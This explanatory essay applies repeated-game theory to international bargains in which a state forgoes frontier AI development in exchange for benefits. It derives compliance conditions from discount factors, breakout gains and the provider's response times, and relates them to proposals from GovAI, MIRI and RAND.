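# When a state keeps a promise to forgo frontier AI in exchange for benefits: the repeated-game compliance condition

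## The bargain and the game that describes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which only a few companies can afford to train. Many researchers fear that such systems, or their successors, could help attackers, destabilise relations between states or escape human control, and some want to limit the number of states that build them. One way to do so is a bargain in which a state or coalition that has frontier AI (the provider) gives another state (the recipient) benefits, such as money, advanced chips or access to its models, for as long as the recipient does not develop frontier AI itself. If the recipient starts forbidden development while the deal is in force (a breakout), the provider can stop the benefits.

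No court can compel either side to keep such a promise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that if a treaty's signatories had no technical means of shutting down each other's AI development, "only minor material factors" would bind the great powers. Their main reason to comply would be the damage that cheating would do to their reputations. A stream of benefits is meant to add a stronger material reason. It succeeds only if each side does better, at every point, by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check whether this condition holds.

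### Proposals that contain the exchange

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is the broadest treatment. It is a survey of options and contains no draft treaty. It sorts what a leading AI state could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a portion of the proceeds. Dennis, Manning and colleagues suggest that states could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme tied civilian nuclear technology to limits on its use. They also come close to the bargain in its pure form, arguing that if the promise of benefits is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a risky race. They warn, however,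 that a provider could renege once the recipient had come to depend on it, and that some kinds of sharing could narrow the technical gap and so tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that uses chip sales as the incentive to comply. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check that states meet them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that pass, and a state that failed could regain access by coming back into compliance. Belfield stresses that such chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months, so a buyer who wants to stay competitive has to keep buying. This gives the supplier continuing leverage, which a single large gift would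 not. The condition is milder than forgoing frontier AI, because a state that meets the safeguards may still train frontier models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would probably destroy humanity, asks for much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. States that join could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In a blog post, the same MIRI team describes this access as use of the coalition's supervised computing clusters for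 socially beneficial applications. The penalties it lists are denial of chips, trade restrictions and, for a state that races towards superintelligence, sabotage or seizure of its hardware. Here the members do give up frontier development, but so do the providers, and the punishment goes well beyond the loss of benefits.

Plans also differ on what would count as a breakout. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposed treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that the thresholds for starting regulation ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One draft they cover prohibits training outright only above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty-five times MIRI's limit.

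As of late November 2026, no state is known to have accepted such a bargain. The results of AI diplomacy reported so far are of other kinds. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to found an intergovernmental AI body (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In September, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A ten-country declaration covers supply-chain security and the theft and smuggling of AI technology but, as reported, obliges no signatory to forgo frontier AI (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Later in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US,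 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Neither of the two leading AI powers looks like a willing recipient. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A recipient in this bargain accepts something at least that bad. States further behind seem more likely candidates. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities but had not reached the frontier.

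### One period

Suppose first that the deal lasts for a single period, say a year. At the start of the year the recipient decides whether to comply or break out, and the provider decides whether to provide or withhold the benefits. Neither sees the other's decision before making its own.

To compare the outcomes, give the recipient a payoff of zero when no benefits flow and it develops AI as it likes. This is its no-deal payoff, and the other quantities count up or down from there:

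- The gross benefit, B = 16, is the value to the recipient, per period, of what the provider supplies.
- The cost of restraint, F = 6, is what the recipient gives up per period by not developing frontier AI.
- The net benefit, b = B − F = 10, is how much better the recipient does per period under the deal than without one.
- The breakout gain, G = 40, is the extra payoff in the period of breakout, before the provider responds.

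The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary; nobody has measured these quantities for a real state. Only the proportions between them matter.

The provider's payoffs need no numbers yet, only an order. Assume that it wants restraint, would rather not pay for it, but would sooner pay than go without. The four possible outcomes are then these:

| | Provider provides | Provider withholds |
|---|---|---|
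| **Recipient complies** | Recipient: 10; provider: second-best outcome | Recipient: −6; provider: best outcome |
| **Recipient breaks out** | Recipient: 50; provider: worst outcome | Recipient: 0; provider: third-best outcome |

The 50 is the ordinary net benefit of 10 plus the breakout gain of 40. Of that 40, 6 is the loss from restraint, which a state that breaks out avoids. The remaining 34 represents what it gains by developing frontier AI while the benefits still flow and nobody has reacted, for instance by training a forbidden model on the provider's own chips. A state that holds back and receives no benefits gets −6.

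Whatever the provider does, the recipient does better by breaking out. Breaking out yields 50 rather than 10 if the provider delivers the benefits, and 0 rather than −6 if it withholds them. The provider also does better by withholding, whatever the recipient does, because it saves the expense. Both therefore end up in the bottom right cell, although both prefer the top left one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

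The bottom right cell is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The bargain, in the top left cell, is not an equilibrium because the recipient could gain 40 by breaking out. A one-year deal would therefore collapse if no further deal followed and no one enforced it.

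### Many periods

A continuing deal is different because each side can base its next decision on what the other has just done. In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-period game over and over, and each knows what happened before. A strategy specifies a player's choice in the first period and in every later period, for every possible history. For example, the provider's strategy could be to provide benefits as long as the recipient has complied, and to withhold them forever after any breakout.

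It matters that neither side knows which period will be the last. Suppose both knew that the deal ended after year ten. In year ten there would be no future benefits to lose, so the recipient would break out and the provider would withhold, as in the one-year deal. Nothing done in year nine could change that, so both would act the same way in year nine, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year. Real states may not reason so strictly, but Finke describes a milder form of the problem in agreements with a fixed expiry date, in which developers who felt sure that nobody would renew the limits could spend the final period preparing to speed up.

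To weigh a gain this year against losses in later years, the recipient needs a common measure. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state puts on a payoff one period later. A government with δ near 1 cares about next year almost as much as this one, and a government with δ near 0 hardly looks ahead at all. The present value of a future payoff is its size multiplied by δ once for each period of waiting. With δ = 0.9, chosen only for the example:

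- 10 received now is worth 10.
- 10 received one period from now is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- 10 received two periods from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

The terms keep shrinking, so even an endless stream has a finite total. Call it S. It consists of 10 now plus the same endless stream starting one period later, which is worth 0.9 × S today. Hence S = 10 + 0.9S, and S = 100. For any net benefit and discount factor the same steps give

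S = b / (1 − δ).

If a breakout now ends the deal from the next period on, the recipient still gets the current period's payment but loses all later ones. The present value of that loss is δb/(1 − δ), or 90 in the example. The recipient keeps its promise when the loss is at least as large as G.

### Threats that a provider would carry out

The calculation assumes that the provider really would stop providing the benefits. Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of this assumption. A provider might threaten to respond to a breakout by permanently ending all trade with the recipient, even though its own factories depend on the recipient's minerals. If the recipient believes the threat, it complies, and the provider never has to act on it. Neither side can gain by changing only its own plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But carrying out the threat after a breakout would hurt the provider,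 and a recipient that saw this would not be deterred.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter test that rules out such cases. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a given history, including histories that neither side expects, such as a breakout under a deal that was working well. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no party would gain by departing from its strategy after any history. Each party would therefore carry out its threats if the occasion arose.

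Withholding benefits has an advantage over most punishments because it is in the provider's own interest once both sides expect the deal to fail. The table shows that the provider does better to withhold when the recipient is breaking out, and the recipient does better to break out when the provider is withholding, so neither gains by trying to revive the deal alone. The harsher measures in MIRI's plan, such as sanctions and the seizure of hardware, might frighten a recipient more, but they can also be costly and dangerous for the coalition, so it is less clear that the coalition would carry them out.

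### What the simplest model assumes

The simplest version of the repeated game rests on four assumptions, and each of them may fail for AI.

1. The game is the same in every period, so B, F and G never change. AI technology does change, and quickly. Scholefield and colleagues report that improved algorithms steadily lower the computing power needed to train a given model, which is why the drafts they reviewed provide for revising the thresholds. A breakout may also change the game for good, if it leaves the recipient with a frontier system of its own and less need of the provider.

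2. The provider sees a breakout after one period. A recipient that can hide its project for three periods collects the benefits for three periods while it works. Scher and colleagues take concealment seriously enough to ban any concentration of computing power above the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities, and at first they would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

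3. The provider can stop the benefits at once. This is plausible for a model that runs on the provider's own servers. It is much less so for chips that already stand in the recipient's data centres, which go on working until they wear out or fall behind.

4. The recipient has no other supplier. Belfield points out that many steps in the production of advanced chips depend on one company, and that all the countries that matter for production are American allies. Models are easier to come by. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the GovAI report, note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models, hundreds of millions of times in all. Whatever a recipient could get elsewhere does not belong in B, because the provider cannot take it away.

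## The compliance condition and the patience it requires

In the example, a recipient that breaks out gains 40 and loses future benefits worth 90. The loss is 90 only if the provider never resumes the benefits. Game theorists call a strategy that ends cooperation forever after one violation a grim trigger. A real provider might relent after some years, and a later section covers shorter withdrawals.

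The harshest threat is still the natural place to start. Game Theory 101's student lesson *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains why: if this threat cannot make the players cooperate, no other strategy will. This holds here as long as the provider can punish only by withholding benefits. The recipient can always develop AI on its own and get its no-deal payoff of zero, so no pattern of withholding can leave it with less.

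### Deriving the condition

Suppose the deal is in force and nobody has broken it. If the recipient complies forever, it receives the net benefit b every period, a stream worth b / (1 − δ).

If it breaks out now, it receives b + G in the current period and zero from the next period on, so the whole plan is worth b + G. (A later section drops the assumption that the gain from a breakout lasts only one period.) Complying is at least as good when

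b / (1 − δ) ≥ b + G.

Subtracting b from both sides gives the compliance condition, with the lost future benefits on the left:

δb / (1 − δ) ≥ G.

To find how patient the recipient must be, multiply both sides by 1 − δ, which gives δb ≥ G − δG, and collect the terms in δ:

δ ≥ G / (G + b).

With b = 10 and G = 40, the threshold for δ is 40/50, or 0.8. Complying is worth 100 at δ = 0.9 and 33.3 at δ = 0.7, while breaking out is worth 50 in both cases. At δ = 0.8 the two are equal, which theorists count as compliance, though a sensible provider would want some margin.

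The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to b. If a breakout gains as much as one period of net benefit, the threshold is 0.5. At four periods, as in the example, it is 0.8, and at nine it is 0.9.

The threat is credible at any level of patience. The one-period table showed that neither side gains by trying alone to revive a deal that has collapsed. *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, proves the general rule that repeating an equilibrium of the one-period game forever is always subgame-perfect.

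The deal lasts only if the provider is patient too. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, starts from the known result that when players differ in patience, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if each player's discount factor is above some threshold. A very patient recipient therefore cannot make up for an impatient provider. A section below covers the provider's side of the deal.

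### The general formula

The same steps work for any deal of this kind. Let C be the payoff per period from complying, D the payoff in the period of breakout, and P the payoff per period during the punishment. Complying is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, which rearranges to δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from breaking the deal. The bottom is that gain plus C − P, the loss in each later period. In the recipient's column of the one-period payoff table, C is 10 (the deal works), D is 50 (the recipient breaks out while the provider provides) and P is 0 (the deal has ended), so the threshold is again 40/50. The fourth payoff, −6 for holding back without receiving the benefits, does not appear because neither plan leads to that outcome. In the standard prisoner's dilemma in the LSE notes, C, D and P are 2, 3 and 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

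*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the payoffs so that D is 1 and P is 0. The only payoff left in the condition is r, the reward for cooperating, and the condition becomes r + δ − 1 ≥ 0. In the AI example, r is 10/50, or 0.2. The left-hand side measures the distance from the threshold, which is 0.1 at δ = 0.9 and −0.1 at δ = 0.7.

Political scientists applied this formula to treaties well before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that first bargain over an agreement and then enforce it with a grim trigger. His condition looks different because time is continuous and a violation goes unnoticed for some lag, but it is the same fraction if δ is the weight a state puts on payoffs one lag later. A longer lag lowers δ, so slow detection has the same effect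 as impatience.

Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to renege. A weak state will put up with worse terms than a strong one, since it suffers more when cooperation fails (its P in the formula is lower). A recipient whose economy would suffer badly without the provider is therefore easier to hold to a deal than one with good alternatives.

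According to *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), economists commonly take a higher critical discount factor to mean that cooperation is less likely. This goes further than the derivation, which shows only that compliance can be an equilibrium when δ is above 0.8. There is also an equilibrium at every δ, including 0.99, in which the provider never delivers the benefits and the recipient never forgoes frontier AI.

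### Why checking one departure is enough

So far we have compared compliance only with breaking out at once. But the recipient has countless other options, such as complying for five years and then breaking out, or breaking out, stopping and starting again. The one-shot deviation principle means we don't have to check each one. In a repeated game with discounting, if no player can ever gain by departing from its strategy in a single period and then returning to it, no player can gain from any longer series of departures.

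The proof in the LSE notes starts with a plan that does better than the original strategy and departs from it a finite number of times. Working backwards, it undoes the last departure. If the gain disappears, that departure was profitable by itself, and a check of single departures would have found it. If the gain survives, the plan has one fewer departure, and the proof repeats the step on the new last one. This eventually leads to a single profitable departure.

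A plan with infinitely many departures has no last one from which to argue backward, but discounting makes the distant departures negligible. Suppose that at δ = 0.9 such a plan gains the recipient 20 in present value. No period can bring the recipient more than 50, so everything it could collect from 38 periods ahead onwards is worth less than 10 today. Removing all the departures after that point therefore leaves a gain of at least 10 from a finite number of departures, to which the backward argument applies.

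The principle can fail when payoffs are not discounted. In the counterexample from the notes, a person chooses *a* or *b* in every period, forever, and receives 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* gives her 0 when she could get 1, but switching to *a* in a single period still gives her 0.

The principle means that waiting does not make a breakout worthwhile for the recipient. At δ = 0.9, breaking out today leaves it 50 worse off than complying. Breaking out five years from now leaves it 50 × 0.9⁵, or about 30, worse off in today's terms. The later the breakout, the smaller the loss, but it never becomes a gain because the recipient faces the same choice in year five as it does today. If G grew over time, a state could have good reason to comply now and break out later, so the condition would have to hold in each period separately.

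### How large the benefit has to be

A provider has little influence over a recipient's patience, but it does decide what to offer. Writing B − F for b and solving for B gives the smallest gross benefit that is enough to secure compliance:

B ≥ F + G(1 − δ)/δ.

F makes up for what the recipient loses by holding back, and the rest is a premium that keeps a breakout from being worthwhile. At δ = 0.9 the sum is 6 + 40 × 0.1/0.9, or about 10.44, so the B of 16 in the example is more than enough. At δ = 0.8 it is exactly enough.

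The table keeps F at 6 and adds, for comparison, a breakout gain twice as large.

| δ | Premium, G = 40 | Smallest sufficient B, G = 40 | Smallest sufficient B, G = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.00 | 46.00 | 86.00 |
| 0.6 | 26.67 | 32.67 | 59.33 |
| 0.7 | 17.14 | 23.14 | 40.29 |
| 0.8 | 10.00 | 16.00 | 26.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.44 | 10.44 | 14.89 |
| 0.95 | 2.11 | 8.11 | 10.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 6.40 | 6.81 |

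An increase in the recipient's patience lowers the price most when the recipient is impatient. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.6 saves the provider 13.33 per period, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 saves 4.04. Doubling the breakout gain also affects the price most when the recipient is impatient, adding 40 at δ = 0.5 but only 0.40 at δ = 0.99.

Unlike the premium, the cost of restraint, F, has to be covered in full however patient the recipient is. G includes F, the 6 that a state saves when it stops holding back, so if the rest of G stays the same, each extra unit of F raises the benefit the provider must offer by 1/δ, or 1.11 at δ = 0.9. F makes up more of that benefit than the premium does when δ is above about 0.87, and less when δ is below it.

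A provider that overestimates a recipient's δ can pay too little to prevent breakout. If it believes δ is 0.9 and pays 10.44, but the true figure is 0.8, the payment is 5.56 too low and the recipient will break out. Maor studies this kind of uncertainty, in which each player knows its own patience but has incomplete information about the other's.

Instead of paying more, the parties can try to make a breakout less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes this approach for AI chips with built-in means of enforcing agreed rules. In response to the objection that states would have too much to gain by defecting from an AI agreement, it examines under which type of agreement defecting first would least increase a state's chance of winning the race. The model has two rivals and no paying provider, but this increase corresponds to G. Reducing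 G by 10 would save a provider 10 per period at δ = 0.5 and 1.11 at δ = 0.9.

The formula treats B and G as independent, which suits money better than chips. If the benefit is useful for building frontier AI, a larger offer also raises the breakout gain, which offsets part of the added incentive to comply.

### Joining and complying

A state does better inside the deal than outside it whenever b is above zero, which in the example means B above 6. At δ = 0.9, however, it will keep the deal only if B is at least 10.44. If B falls between these figures, the state would sign the deal and then break it. Suppose the provider offers 8. The net benefit is 2, so complying forever is worth 20, breaking out is worth 42 and never joining is worth 0. The state therefore signs, takes the first payment and starts building frontier AI.

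The gap between the two figures is the premium in the table, which is 40 at δ = 0.5 and only 0.40 at δ = 0.99. For any b above zero, some δ below 1 is high enough for compliance. The LSE notes prove the general result, a theorem by the economist James Friedman that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-period game.

A state that intends to cheat from the first day would accept even less. It would sign whenever b + G is above zero, even if the offer does not cover the cost of restraint. Fearon similarly writes that when nobody expects a treaty to be enforceable, a state may as well concede the other side's terms "with no intention of observing the agreement". A recipient's signature is therefore weak evidence that the benefits are large enough to keep it compliant.

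*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives two reasons why compliance with climate agreements can be a harder problem than membership. A country decides on membership once, at the beginning, but it decides every day whether to comply. And a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, comes to a different conclusion about public goods such as the ozone layer, where outsiders enjoy the benefits too. The difficulty there is getting countries to join, and once a treaty has done that, compliance comes "free of charge". This is because the worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as if it had left the treaty, so a penalty that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating.

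That argument does not apply well to a bargain over AI benefits. The provider can shut out non-members, so a state gains nothing by staying outside, and joining is easy. A recipient that cheats can also use the provider's benefits while it builds, which an outsider cannot do. That advantage accounts for 34 of the breakout gain of 40.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies both tests to a pair of countries that agree to restrain AI development. A country that secretly goes ahead gets the larger breakout payoff unless its rival catches it within a certain window of time, in which case it gets only what it would have gotten from the race without an agreement. More monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but each country pays for the monitoring, so it also makes the agreement less worth joining. In the worked example, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches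 about 32 percent. A breakout at that point would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a country that miscalculated, or did not care about the odds, would probably get away with it.

In the bargain over benefits, the two tests do not conflict for the recipient because a larger B helps with both, but the provider has to supply that larger B.

Patience can delay the signing of a deal. Fearon models the bargaining stage as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. The more the states care about the future, the more they value a lasting improvement in terms, and the more reason they have to hold out for one. In his model, the expected delay grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Small benefits would be enough to keep a recipient with a δ of 0.99 in a deal, but it might bargain for years before signing.

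### Why past benefits do not deter

Only future benefits affect the compliance condition. Suppose the recipient has already received a net benefit of 10 a year for twenty years. It keeps that total whether it complies or breaks out, so the total appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The recipient therefore has exactly the same reason to comply as it had on the first day.

A provider that pays everything in advance therefore gets very little restraint for its money. At δ = 0.9, an endless stream of 16 per period is worth 160 today. Paying in instalments keeps the recipient in the deal, but after a single payment of 160 the recipient expects no further payments and still bears a cost of restraint of 6 in every later period. Complying from then on is worth −60, so the recipient does better to start building as soon as the money arrives. The two offers cost the provider the same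 if it discounts the future at the same rate as the recipient.

Past benefits can still affect compliance by changing what the state stands to gain or lose in the future. A state that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around the provider's models would suffer more from losing them than it would have in the first year, so its B has risen. Money already paid into an account that the provider can freeze is also something the state can still lose. But chips the state has stockpiled, or engineers it has trained at the provider's expense, make a breakout more rewarding or life without the deal more comfortable, so the provider has to offer more to get the same restraint.

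## What sets the discount factor

So far δ has been a number picked for the example. A real government's δ depends on how strongly it prefers benefits now to benefits later, how likely it thinks the deal is to end for reasons outside its control, and how long the provider takes to stop the benefits after a breakout. The provider can do little about the government's impatience, but it can often stop the benefits sooner.

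### Impatience, outside risk and delay

Let r be the yearly rate at which a payoff loses weight solely because it lies in the future. At r = 0.03, a benefit due in a year counts for e^(−0.03), or about 97 percent, of the same benefit today (e ≈ 2.718).

Let h be the yearly rate at which outside events, such as a war, a change of government or a technical breakthrough that makes the benefits worthless, end the deal. At h = 0.1, a deal that both sides keep survives the next year with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. If it ends, the recipient goes back to its no-deal payoff of zero. The risk that a benefit never arrives reduces its value in the same way as a delay does, so h adds to r, and a benefit due in t years has the weight e^(−(r+h)t).

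Finally, let T be the time in years between the breakout and the withdrawal of benefits. In the earlier sections this delay was one period, because the recipient collected one more payment and then nothing. A period is therefore as long as the provider's response, and

δ = e^(−(r+h)T).

A government with a δ of 0.9 when the provider responds within a year has an r + h of 0.105. If the provider took three years, the same government's δ would be 0.73, below the threshold of 0.8 in the example.

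A slow response also gives the recipient more time to exploit the benefits. To include this, treat the payoffs as continuous flows. The recipient gets b per year under the deal and b + g per year between breakout and response, where g is the yearly gain from the breakout. Complying forever is worth b/(r+h). Breaking out is worth (b+g)(1−δ)/(r+h), the value of T years at the higher rate and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when δ ≥ g/(b+g), the same threshold as before with g in place of G. Putting in the formula for δ and solving for T gives

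T ≤ ln(1 + b/g) / (r + h).

With b = 10 and g = 40, the longest response time at which the recipient still complies is 2.2 years when r + h is 0.1 and about nine months when r + h is 0.3.

| r + h | Longest response time, b = 10 | Longest response time, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 0.1 | 2.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.2 | 13 months | 2.0 years |
| 0.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
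| 0.5 | 5 months | 10 months |

Halving r + h doubles the time the provider can take. Doubling the net benefit doesn't quite do so.

Nine months is a short time for the provider to notice the breakout, confirm it, decide what to do and stop the benefits. If noticing, confirming and deciding took three months each, they would use up all nine months. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a recipient that built one unnoticed could be training a forbidden model well before the benefits stopped. The formula also assumes that the gain from the breakout stops when the benefits do. If the gain lasts longer, the provider has less than nine months.

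### Leaders who may lose office

The people who run a government may soon leave office. If a president expects to be gone in about three years whatever she does, and doesn't care what happens after that, her departure alone adds about 0.33 to h. With r = 0.03, the longest response time falls to a little over seven months.

The effect is different if the leader would lose office *because* of the breakout. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith 2000) models a prisoner's dilemma between two countries in which each refuses to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but only while that leader holds office. Her citizens can then restore cooperation by replacing her. They will do so if removing her is no worse for them than losing the cooperation, which is worth 90 in the AI example at δ = 0.9.

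A leader whom the citizens would remove therefore weighs the breakout gain G against losing her job. If she values each period in office at w, her threshold for δ is G/(G + w). The net benefit b does not affect this threshold, because the country gets its benefits back as soon as she is gone. With G = 40, a leader who values office at 10 needs a δ of 0.8, and one who values it at 40 needs only 0.5.

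States sometimes punish in this way. McGillivray and Smith describe how the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. After he died in 1999, they quickly offered his son's government money and trade, although there was little sign that its policies would differ.

The approach is weaker when the offence is an AI programme. A new government in Jordan could change the foreign policy it inherited, but one that took power after an AI breakout would inherit chips, engineers and perhaps a nearly finished model. The provider would have to insist that the new government give these up before the benefits resumed. The citizens might also approve of the breakout, in which case the leader would have no reason to fear them.

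Elections can have a similar effect. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, find that leaders with limited but renewable terms can sometimes sustain cooperation more easily than leaders who stay in office forever, because the hope of re-election disciplines them. An earlier version, Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, finds that efficient cooperation lasts only if leaders can stand for re-election.

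Wars provide some evidence for this. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017) report that democracies almost never fight each other, but that this pattern disappears when at least one of the two has binding term limits. In democracies with a two-term limit, conflicts are more likely in the second term. Voters can see a war much more easily than a secret training run, so the prospect of re-election probably restrains leaders less on AI. Still, a provider has more to fear from a leader in a final term than from one whose re-election depends on keeping the deal.

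The recipient also has to guess who will govern the provider. According to Finke, the United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it soon afterwards and then gave notice again four years later. Suppose the provider holds an election every four years, and each one has a 20 percent chance of bringing in a government that stops the benefits. Averaged over time, this adds 0.056 to h. For a recipient with r = 0.03 and no other risks, the longest response time falls from 7.4 years to 2.6. Because the risk is concentrated at elections rather than spread evenly, the recipient has least to lose just before one.

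Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, model talks in which one government may lose an election and any agreement reached beforehand becomes the starting point for renegotiation. They find that the threat of replacement sometimes improves the prospects of reaching an agreement and sometimes makes the talks fail. Once a deal is in place, however, the chance that a new government will stop the benefits regardless of the recipient's behavior can only weaken the recipient's reason to comply.

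### When AI itself may end the deal

A government may also expect AI to end the deal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most or all of the mental work people now do. If one appeared, access to last year's models might be worth nothing, or the provider might no longer care whether the recipient kept its promise.

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from a few years to several decades. We can convert a forecast into a value of h by assuming that the risk is the same every year. If a government thinks there is an even chance that AI will end the deal within m years, then h = ln 2/m. The table compares three governments with the same time preference, r = 0.03, but different forecasts. The last column gives the smallest sufficient gross benefit when the provider takes a year to respond, with F = 6 and g = 40.

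| Even chance that AI ends the deal within | h | Longest response time, b = 10 | Smallest sufficient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.35 | 7 months | 24.3 |
| 6 years | 0.12 | 18 months | 12.3 |
| 24 years | 0.03 | 3.8 years | 8.4 |

The government with the shortest forecast needs almost three times the benefit of the one with the longest. The running example's benefit of 16 is more than enough for two of these governments but too little for the third. A provider that wins support for restraint by arguing that AGI is close may also convince the recipient that the benefits will not last.

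Assuming a constant risk is crude, because a government that expects the risk to rise as the technology improves could comply now and plan to break out later. It may also be unclear when the deal has ended. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so the two sides could disagree about whether it has happened.

The provider also has to work out what the recipient believes. Standard results for repeated games assume that all players know the exact discount factor, that they know the others know it, and so on. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) calls this "undoubtedly a strong assumption". It is especially strong here because δ depends on private guesses about elections and AI.

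*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the race to AGI as a repeated game between two countries, such as the United States and China. In each round, each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace of development. With probability p, neither reaches AGI, both receive a return on their progress so far, and the game continues. Otherwise, one country reaches AGI and the game ends. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, the arrival of AGI also reduces both countries' payoffs by an amount that represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

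The countries in this model do not discount the future for any other reason, so p serves as the discount factor δ. Abraham and colleagues test a grim trigger, in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate until the game ends. When p is close to 1, the trigger sustains restraint as long as the returns before the game ends are higher when both hold back than when both accelerate. When p is lower, the advantage of being first and the shared cost matter more.

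As an invented example, suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 50 and that the shared cost is 10. The return per round is 3 if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 5 for a country that accelerates alone. The condition for restraint then holds at p = 0.75, when AGI takes four rounds to arrive on average, but fails at p = 0.7.

The model may overstate how easy restraint is, because it holds p constant whatever the countries do. Accelerating changes which country reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives. A real race would probably bring AGI sooner and so reduce the value of future cooperation. Abraham and colleagues list the constant p as a limitation, along with the assumption that both countries have the same payoffs and information. Neither country pays the other to hold back, so the model has no counterpart to B.

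Repetition can also make cooperation harder. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, starts from a game between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and finds that repeated play adds to the competitive pressure. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, models two sides dividing a resource while their bargaining strength changes. His model predicts worse outcomes when further rounds are more likely, because these shifts make promises harder to keep. A patient recipient that expects the provider's lead to grow might likewise prefer to break out while it can still catch up.

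### A known last payment

All of this assumes that nobody knows when the deal will end. Suppose instead that the benefits come once a year, the provider responds after one year, δ is 0.9, and both sides know the date of the last payment. If n payments are still to come after the current one, a breakout costs the recipient

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Six remaining payments are worth 42.2 today, slightly more than the breakout gain of 40. Five are worth 36.9, so the recipient breaks out once fewer than six payments remain, which happens in year five of a ten-year deal.

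A provider that expects this will not provide the benefits in year five, and by the backward reasoning in the first section, the deal then fails in every earlier year, back to year one. How far a real deal would unravel depends on how far ahead each side looks and how far ahead it thinks the other side looks.

The argument holds only if mutual default is the only equilibrium of the one-year game. In the one-round version of the RAND model, holding back together is also an equilibrium if the shared harm from accelerating exceeds the advantage it brings. Two countries that both saw the danger this way could keep their agreement up to a known final day. The recipient in our example cannot, because breaking out is always better for it in a single year.

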